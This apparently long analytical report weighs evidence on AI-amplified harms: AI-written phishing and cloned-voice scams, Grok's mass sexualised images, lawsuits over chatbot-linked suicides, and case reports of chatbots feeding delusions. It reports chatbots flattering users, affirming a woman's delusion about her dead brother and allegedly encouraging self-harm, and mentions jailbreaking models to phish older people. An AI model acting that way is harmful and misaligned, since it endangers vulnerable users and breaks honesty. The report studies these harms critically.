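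The evidence on phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give away information, points to lower costs more than to greater skill. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that people clicked the link in 54% of emails researched and written by AI, 54% of those by human experts, and 12% of those in a control group. Few criminals can afford an expert for every victim, so AI could increase expected harm by raising the number of good attempts and, for fraudsters who would otherwise send generic emails, the success rate.

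In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of people rated phishing emails that AI wrote using public social media data, and a second group rated samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The first group found its emails less suspicious, especially the more personal ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of AI's writing from the effect of the personal details, which a patient human could also look up.

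There is less evidence on older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 (11%) clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The study shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI-written phishing works better.

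### Cloned voices

In the best-known voice scam, a caller who sounds like a grandchild claims to have been arrested or in an accident and begs for money. Software can now copy a voice well enough to fool many listeners. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. They identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time.

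Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used the openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. They played 22 people 16 short clips, half read by humans and half by generic AI voices. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The clips used only two human readers and two artificial voices, so the result may partly reflect those particular voices.

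These listeners didn't know the speakers, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well, such as a grandmother. On the other hand, a volunteer judging clips is calmer than a grandmother who thinks there has been an accident. Recognising a fake may not be enough to protect someone, since Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people went along with scam calls despite being suspicious.

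Practice doesn't seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners better at recognizing them. Checking the caller's identity is more promising. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), researchers held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. Many had already agreed on a code word with their families, and others would ask a question that only a relative could answer. Many relied on contacting a family member directly, though some pointed out that this fails if nobody picks up. It would also fail for someone like Margaret, who has stopped talking to her family.

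Reported losses from these calls are small so far. The FBI's account of AI-related fraud puts losses from distress scams, which include callers posing as grandchildren, at just over $5 million. That is about 0.6% of all AI-related losses.

### Why the count is both too low and too high

Suppose Margaret reports losing her £14,000 to a charming man and a fake trading site. She has no idea that a language model wrote his messages, so she doesn't mention AI and her complaint isn't counted. If she added that her own chatbot had congratulated her on the investment, her complaint would meet the definition because it mentions AI, even though she still wouldn't know that the fraudster used it. A complaint about a scheme that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" would also count, even if the criminals had written every word themselves.

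The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap would look the same if most fraudsters used no AI. The interviews with scam workers are much better evidence. If the operations they describe are typical, AI had some part in most of the $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment scams, about a third of all reported losses.

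A simple formula shows how little the count reveals on its own. Let *s* be the share of complaints in which the offender really used AI, *m* the share of those that mention AI, and *f* the share of the other complaints that mention AI anyway. The recorded share *r* is then

$$r = s\,m + (1-s)\,f$$

The recorded share for 2025 was 2.2%. Nobody has measured *m* or *f*, so the table uses invented values to show which true shares would be consistent with that figure.

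| AI cases that mention AI (*m*) | Other cases that mention AI (*f*) | True share of AI cases (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.4% |

The formula also shows why a rise next year would be hard to interpret. If news coverage made victims twice as likely to mention AI, the recorded share in the first row would go from 2.2% to 4.1% with no increase in crime.

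beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a Consumer Federation of America estimate that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including unreported losses, and that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. Both figures are about 7.1 times the corresponding totals reported to the FBI. The AI estimate therefore appears to be the FBI's AI-related total with a multiplier applied, so it has the same errors as that total.

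### Has AI increased fraud?

Reported losses from internet crime rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. If AI had caused all the losses in the AI-related complaints, they would account for about a fifth of the increase. AI's real contribution could be smaller, because many of those victims might have fallen for the same scam without it, or larger, because other victims never noticed that AI was used.

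Trends in particular crimes give mixed evidence on whether AI is increasing fraud. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money. Losses recorded by the FBI rose only 3%, from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025, although fluent writing and cloned voices ought to help with this crime. Losses to investment fraud grew by 89% over the same two years. Losses to romance and confidence fraud barely changed in 2024, when scam workers were starting to use ChatGPT, then rose by 38% in 2025.

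AI became available to all these criminals at about the same time, so such different trends suggest that other causes matter a great deal. A delay between adopting a tool and profiting from it could explain the jump, and better defences at companies could explain the flat figures for business email, but both explanations were proposed after the figures were known.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. A change in how people report phishing, or in how the FBI classifies it, is more likely than criminals switching so completely to older targets in two years.

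Most of the crimes in these reports existed before AI. Fraudsters already posed as lovers, bosses and grandchildren, but language models and other AI tools make the work cheaper and the impersonation more convincing. The best evidence that AI amplifies such crime is that criminals with already profitable operations have adopted these tools, and that the tools match or beat humans in small experiments. AI therefore probably increases fraud to some extent, but the crime figures can't be used to determine how much.

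### Sexual images made with AI

AI makes a larger difference to sexual exploitation than to fraud, because offenders can now use an image generator to make a sexual picture of a victim from an ordinary photograph. In sextortion, offenders threaten to publish intimate pictures unless the victim sends money or more pictures. Before image generators, they usually had to trick the victim into sending the first one.

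The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, but its figures don't separate those that involved AI-made images. It tagged 7,239 complaints as sexual crimes against children, and 214 of these, or 3%, also mentioned AI. The figures count complaints, not images or children, and a child whose picture has been altered may never find out.

The 2025 figure of 7,239 also can't be compared with the 4,472 such complaints in 2024. The earlier figures listed crimes against children as a separate type of crime. For 2025, the FBI instead uses a tag that it can attach to complaints of any type, such as extortion. Some of the apparent rise may come from this change.

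The largest documented episode involved Grok's account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photographs of real people and it posted the results publicly. Newswav reports that X introduced the feature on 29 December 2025. Two days later Elon Musk, who owns both X and Grok's developer, shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

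Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, classified a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and rated 65% as sexualised, or about 3 million in total. Its estimate is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

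The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a total of 4.6 million images for the period, so each sampled image represents about 230 images, which implies roughly 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure would be between about 19,000 and 28,000, if the images were classified correctly.

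The definition of "sexualised" creates greater uncertainty. It covered sexual poses, underwear and swimwear, and fluids meant to look sexual, which means many of the images didn't show nudity, though they could still be abusive. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes how a user had Grok turn a child's before-school selfie into a picture of her in a bikini.

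Consent is uncertain too. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some people, like Musk, were posting pictures of themselves. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, omits this qualification. Its AI-generated summary describes the estimated 3 million images as "sexualized deepfake images" and refers to non-consensual and illegal content. Anyone who counted harms from this entry would treat every picture in the estimate as abuse.

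Even so, the evidence for amplification is much stronger here than for fraud. If all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised images of women, the lower estimate of 1.8 million would still be nearly six times as many. The number of images also dropped significantly after X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. The steep rise when the tool became popular and the fall when it became harder to access are difficult to explain unless the tool contributed to the increase.

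Some users might otherwise have used existing "nudifying" apps, but those apps didn't post their output on a large social network, where a woman's colleagues and followers could see it. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a website that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough, because an explicit video can do more damage than a picture in a bikini, and nobody has counted how many different people appear in Grok's images.

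Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, after the surge, and that images remained available at their direct web addresses even after the posts were gone. By then X had blocked its public Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothes, but Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website, and neither estimate would include those images.

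## Clinical reports and court cases about chatbot users

In lawsuits against chatbot makers, the person harmed is usually the user, whereas crime reports mostly describe people who used AI against somebody else. The suits concern suicides, psychotic episodes and dangerous medical advice. They and psychiatrists' case reports describe what happened to individuals in far more detail than surveys or crime figures can, but almost all the claims in the lawsuits are unproven. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a court-record review on an app company's website, reports that as of 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

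### The cases against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) alleged that the chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him, and that the company had designed them to keep children engaged by replacing real relationships.

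The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out all her claims, and that the law on defective products didn't apply because the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that point. She held that the app counted as a product where the claims concerned defects in it, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas expressed in it.

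That line is hard to draw for the harm Garcia described. A missing age check is a matter of design, and so partly is a character that tells a lonely boy it loves him, but any harm the character does comes through words. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, argues that Conway gave the First Amendment only a cursory analysis and that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The comparison with other media is imperfect, since a novel doesn't reply to what its reader confides, but this case will not settle the matter.

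In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and in October Garcia's side withdrew the case permanently. KEYT reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the court record. Companies also settle claims they think they would win, so a settlement is not an admission. Garcia's settlement ended her chance to obtain internal documents and question the company's staff under oath, so the public learned less than it would have from a trial.

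Kentucky's attorney general brought a separate suit in January 2026, and an unredacted version of the complaint became public in October. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or hurt themselves. Oberoi couldn't get the app to repeat this behaviour, but the company had added safeguards by then, so the test is weak evidence about what the app did in 2025. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy a few days later and blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

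### The cases against OpenAI

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his death, and MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death among their claims. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. The company said that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he broke OpenAI's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

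These accounts are largely compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still do harm in its other replies. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check which side's selection is more representative.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The statement was about ChatGPT in general, not the Raine case. Most of the families describe long conversations, so the admission makes their accounts more believable, but it doesn't establish what happened in any one case.

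In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 suits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and Raine's father opposed it. Lawyers had originally asked the court to group eight cases. Five of these concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that the group also includes a case about a murder-suicide, in which ChatGPT allegedly contributed to harming someone other than the user.

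By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). This growth is a poor measure of whether the harm is spreading, because a few law firms specialise in these cases and each case that makes the news may lead other families to contact them.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families will be unable to rely on strict liability, which requires proof that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. They would have to prove causation either way.

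One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised dark ideas unprompted, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy wrote about suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count proves little because these are ordinary terms in ancient philosophy. The alleged failure to end the conversation or alert anyone is much more serious, if the transcripts confirm it.

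Misinformation is more central to another suit, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Cause may be easier to establish than in a suicide case, because doctors know what tends to happen when a patient stops taking such a drug. The parents would still have to show that she followed the schedule and would not have stopped taking the drug without it.

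State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits filed on 14 October 2026, after one by Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without any basis. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. A state can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death, so a victory would be weaker evidence that AI amplifies harm than a verdict for one of the families.

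| Case | Allegation | Court decisions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI, its founders and Google | The app caused a 14-year-old's death | Most claims could proceed; no finding on whether they were true | Settled, and withdrawn permanently on 15 October |
| Two Texas parents against the same companies and founders | The app was defective and harmed their children | None on the substance | Settled, and dismissed permanently on 21 October |
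| Raine and other users or families against OpenAI | ChatGPT's design caused deaths and psychological harm | One court should manage the cases together; no finding of liability | 33 grouped suits pending on 1 December |
| Nine states against OpenAI | False claims of safety, among others | None by 25 October | Pending |

### What psychiatrists have reported

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, before there were cases to study. News stories about "AI psychosis" followed in 2025. The term, which is not a diagnosis, covers both people who had never been psychotic and people whose long-standing illness got worse.

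Østergaard and colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients of a Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients, about 7 in 10,000, whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening a delusion. The true number could be higher, since staff rarely ask about chatbots and may not write down the answer. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient discussed his delusion with ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT made it worse. The researchers had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use chatbots.

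Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, which medical notes usually don't. Jared Moore and colleagues analyzed about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who came to harm, many of them from a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's finding that more than 70% of messages were sycophantic, but wrongly describes the data as "over 391,000 conversations". The study records in detail how such conversations go, but it can't show how often they happen, because it covers so few people and they were chosen because they were harmed. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often chatbots flatter users who come to no harm.

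Lawyers went well beyond this evidence when they wrote, in the request to group the OpenAI cases, that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The research they cite there includes a pilot study of a chatbot intended to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients and a review of brain scans of people with or at risk of schizophrenia, but neither is evidence that a chatbot has made anyone psychotic.

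### How a conversation might feed a delusion

The mechanism that clinicians and researchers propose has four steps:

1. The user states an unusual belief, often as a question or a half-serious idea.
2. The chatbot affirms the belief and elaborates on it, perhaps with an explanation or a next step.
3. The user returns with more, and treats what the chatbot added as evidence.
4. Outside correction falls away, as the user spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who might disagree.

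Psychiatrists have long known of a similar process between people, in which one person comes to share the delusion of someone close to them. Treatment often includes separating the two. Chandra and colleagues reproduced the first three steps in a simulation but assumed that outside correction was missing.

*You're Not Crazy*, a 2025 case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues, is unusually well documented because the doctors had the patient's chat logs as well as her medical history. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. She took a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and had been awake for about 36 hours when she began asking ChatGPT about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

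At this point she was still asking a question and had not yet formed a delusion. ChatGPT could have told her plainly that nothing suggested he had done so. It did warn her that it couldn't replace her brother and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. If it had kept to that answer and asked when she had last slept, the conversation might have ended there.

Instead she pressed the chatbot through another sleepless night, gave it more details about her brother, and urged it to use "magical realism energy". The phrase left it unclear whether she wanted a story or the truth, and the chatbot could have asked. It produced a list of her brother's traces online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. This was a subtle form of misinformation. Software that imitates dead people does exist, so the statement was roughly true, but it was no evidence that her brother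 had left her anything. Together, the real list and the real technology seemed to support that false conclusion.

As she grew more convinced, the chatbot told her she was "not crazy" and was "at the edge of something". The damage to her autonomy is clearest here. A tired person who is starting to doubt her own mind needs that doubt, because it may lead her to stop, sleep or ring a friend. The chatbot would have done better to say that it couldn't judge whether she was well, and that she should talk to somebody who could. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and confused. Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication.

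Exploitation is the hardest of the three harms to find in this case. Grief made her vulnerable, and a company that wants people to use its chatbot has little reason to end a conversation at four in the morning. But nobody has shown that OpenAI profited from her grief or designed the reply to keep her talking. A system that simply went along with what she asked would explain the case at least as well as one that took unfair advantage of her.

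Outside correction can also come from another chatbot. Allan Brooks, one of the people suing OpenAI, spent three weeks in 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. *The New York Times* reported that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Gemini may have answered differently because it had no history of enthusiastic conversation with him, rather than because it is a better judge of mathematics. Developers could copy this by having a second model check what a user is being told, giving it only the claim and not the conversation.

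### The difficulty of showing cause

Even the case with chat logs doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the patient's psychosis, because severe lack of sleep and stimulants can each cause psychosis too. Three months later she became psychotic again and needed another short hospital stay. By then she had resumed long chatbot sessions, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulant. The relapse would have been much stronger evidence that the chatbot was a cause if only the chatbot use had resumed.

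The order of events is also often unclear. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night, so that heavy use is a symptom of the illness. In other cases the illness clearly came first. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. His diagnosis doesn't defeat his claim, since people who are already ill may be the easiest to make worse, but it makes the chatbot's effect harder to isolate because mania can also escalate without encouragement.

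The cases that become public are also a selected sample. A family is more likely to search the phone of someone who has died than of someone who recovered, and more likely to call a lawyer if the phone contains alarming messages. Journalists and medical journals then choose the most striking stories. Nobody collects the conversations in which a similar person told a chatbot something similar and came to no harm.

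The rate of psychotic disorder among chatbot users is unknown, but studies typically find around 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would become psychotic each year even if it had no effect on anyone, and many would have talked to it about their delusions. A few dozen reported cases therefore don't prove that ChatGPT has an effect, but they don't rule one out either. A 1% increase would mean 2,250 extra cases a year, which no existing count would detect.

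Researchers could get better evidence by asking newly ill patients and similar healthy people about their chatbot use in the months before the illness began. They could also check whether hospital admissions among users rose when a company released a more sycophantic model and fell when the company withdrew it. The release date doesn't depend on who was already becoming ill, so this pattern would be harder to explain by people using chatbots more as they became ill.

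Bye and Kuhlmann object to the assumption that chatbots can deceive isolated or traumatised people especially easily. They cite research suggesting that people with histories of betrayal tend to be wary of attachment. They also compare chatbots with addictive medicines. Most patients who take these medicines don't become dependent, so doctors look for individual risk factors instead of treating every patient as compromised. This is a good argument against diagnosing anyone from hours of use alone. It is less help to someone like the patient in Pierre's report, because her most obvious risk factor was that she had not slept, and her chatbot did not ask about sleep.

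### Users who say a chatbot helped

Some users say a chatbot kept them alive. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, published by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in 2024, 3% reported that it had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts. That is about 30 people, roughly the number of suits in the San Francisco group. Their accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as those of the families, and have the same weaknesses. Nobody knows what would have happened to them without Replika. The survey also included only current users who agreed to take part, so it left out anyone who had quit because the app made things worse and anyone who had died.

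The evidence on loneliness is stronger because some of it comes from experiments. In another study by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Those conversations were short, and the longest part of the study lasted a week. Users could also feel better after a conversation and still be harmed over several months.

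The best evidence of a clinical benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to wait. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among its users, considerably more than among those who waited. A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because people on it know they are getting no attention. The trial also isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Character.AI would help, because Therabot's makers trained it on therapeutic conversations and had staff monitor its messages so they could step in if a user was at risk.

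## How fast institutions have responded

Courts are often the last institution to act on a new harm. A company can withdraw a product within days and a regulator can issue an order within weeks, but a legislature may take years to pass a law. The response time therefore depends on which action one counts. The table lists four American episodes, with the time since the first documented harm in brackets.

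| Episode | First documented harm | First official action | Binding rule in force | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocalls in a cloned voice | Calls to voters, 21 January 2024 | New Hampshire announces an investigation, 22 January 2024 (1 day) | Federal ruling on AI voices, 8 February 2024 (18 days) | Telephone company settles for $1 million, August 2024 (7 months) |
| Companion chatbots and minors | Lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death, October 2024 | Texas opens an investigation, December 2024 (7 weeks) | California's law, 1 January 2026 (14 months) | No court had found a company liable by 25 October 2026 (24 months) |
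| Sexual deepfakes | Press report on face-swapped pornography, December 2017 | Virginia passes a ban, March 2019 (15 months) | Virginia, July 2019 (19 months); whole country, May 2025 (7 years 5 months) | First conviction under the federal law, April 2026 (8 years 4 months) |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Release of the update, 25 April 2025 | State attorneys general write to developers, December 2025 (7 months) | No rule required the withdrawal | State lawsuits still pending on 25 October 2026 (18 months) |

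### The robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) reports that the calls reached an estimated 25,000 people and appeared to come from a local Democratic official's number. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to organizing them, according to Fortune (2024). Geoffrey Starks, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, said that Kramer had needed only an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150 (*Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, 2024).

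New Hampshire's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. On 31 January the FCC's chair promised action, and the commissioners adopted a ruling on 2 February and released it on 8 February, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*. The ruling confirmed that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts automated calls.

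The FCC could move this fast because it was interpreting an existing law. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that the agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, and that many of the comments it received urged this interpretation. An agency can't adopt new rules through this kind of inquiry, but it can clarify existing ones, and a clarification takes effect immediately.

However, nobody was punished under the new ruling. Neither Kramer nor Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, was ever accused of breaking the robocall law (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls*, 2024). The FCC pursued Kramer for faking the caller's number, which would also have been illegal if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo settled for $1 million in August, and the FCC fined Kramer $6 million on 26 September,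 about eight months after the calls (FCC, *Forfeiture Order*, 2024).

Imposing a fine also doesn't guarantee punishment. Kramer told reporters that he wouldn't pay, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. That same month, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the robocall law, so a judge may read the law differently from the clarification that the agency issued in 18 days.

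The starting date also makes the response look faster. Criminals were using cloned voices before anyone imitated Biden, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had warned families about cloned voices in March 2023. The ruling came almost 11 months after that warning.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The quickest remedy came from a company, OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made the model much more flattering. Users posted examples of absurd praise, and on 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

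OpenAI could act within three days because it ran the model on its own computers, anyone could see the problem by opening the app, and nobody had to prove that the flattery had hurt a particular person. Bad publicity presumably helped. A harm that users enjoyed, or that took months to appear, would not have been as obvious or drawn the same publicity.

OpenAI had also missed a chance to avoid the problem. In its account of 2 May, it said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release. But the automated test results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

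Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that withdrawing the update only partly solved the problem, because the incentives in training remained. The dates support their argument, since Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out, and withdrawing it could not have removed the behaviour alleged in his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI. State attorneys general did not write to AI developers about sycophantic and delusional replies until December 2025.

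### The slower episodes

The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death made the risk that companion chatbots pose to minors widely known in October 2024, eight months after he died. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation of Character.AI and other companies within two months. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, a year after the lawsuit, and it took effect in January 2026.

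Italy had acted long before, in February 2023, when its data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no working age check and could give children unsuitable replies. European privacy law already gave the authority the power to issue such an order, so it did not have to wait for a death or a new law. As with the robocall, the regulator stepped in quickly but took much longer to impose a penalty, fining the company €5 million only in April 2025.

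Institutions took longest to respond to sexual deepfakes. The technology site Motherboard reported on face-swapped pornography in December 2017. Virginia banned its distribution in 2019, but publishing such images became a federal crime only in May 2025, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. In April 2026, an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors called the first conviction under the act.

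Responses to the same harm have since become faster. When Grok began posting sexualised images of real people at the end of December 2025, Indonesia blocked it within two weeks, and Britain's Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. South Korea's parliament voted in September 2024 to punish people who possess or watch sexual deepfakes, a month after reports of chat groups that shared such material of schoolgirls and other women.

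In these cases, institutions moved quickly when the harm was easy to see, someone was clearly responsible and an existing law applied, or when public anger was strong enough to produce a new law. They were slower where those conditions were missing. This counts against a general claim that institutions can't keep up with AI, but even a quick response can come too late to prevent harm. Many of Grok's images were online before any regulator acted, and the robocall ruling came after the primary.

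### What causes the delay

Agencies and courts mostly respond to complaints, so they tend to notice one terrible case sooner than a small loss of judgement among many people. If a chatbot flatters hundreds of millions of people a little too much, the total harm could be large even though no single user has much reason to complain. Users did complain about the GPT-4o update because its flattery was ridiculous, but a milder version might have stayed in use for months.

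Institutions can take longer to respond when the cause of a harm is hard to prove. In the companion chatbot cases, a family may have to show that the chatbot contributed to a death that illness or isolation might also explain. The robocall investigators didn't need to show that any voter had stayed home, because faking a caller ID number with harmful intent is illegal in itself. Legislators can shorten the delay by banning a practice instead of its results, but they may then ban practices that do little harm.

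**Data held by companies.** An agency that has to ask for evidence will usually act later than a company that already has it. Outsiders learned that testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update only because OpenAI told them. In September 2025, the FTC had to order seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited their effects on children. The orders came almost a year after the lawsuit over Setzer's death, and they only began a study.

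**Unclear jurisdiction.** A sexual deepfake may involve a victim in one state, an offender in another and a website abroad. For years, the victim's rights depended largely on where the victim and offender were. American law also protects websites from most liability for what their users post, so suing the site was seldom an alternative. Even for the robocall, no single agency had full authority. The FCC could regulate the call but not the voice software, and in September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements. Who should regulate AI is now itself in dispute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

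**Products that change during a case.** Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, while families were suing it and before California's law took effect. This may have protected children, but it also prevented courts and journalists from testing the product described in the complaints. The reporter who tried to reproduce Kentucky's allegations had the same problem. A ruling on an old version may also be of little use in judging the current one. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep old models and test records, though users would lose some privacy if the records include conversations.

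**Machine-written submissions can overwhelm agencies.** Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that public bodies have long relied on the effort of writing to limit how many submissions they receive. Few people will spend an evening writing a comment, an appeal or a request for records, so officials can read what arrives. A language model lets one person send thousands of different, plausible submissions with almost no effort, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them. Each sender gains by submitting more, but the added volume slows everyone's case.

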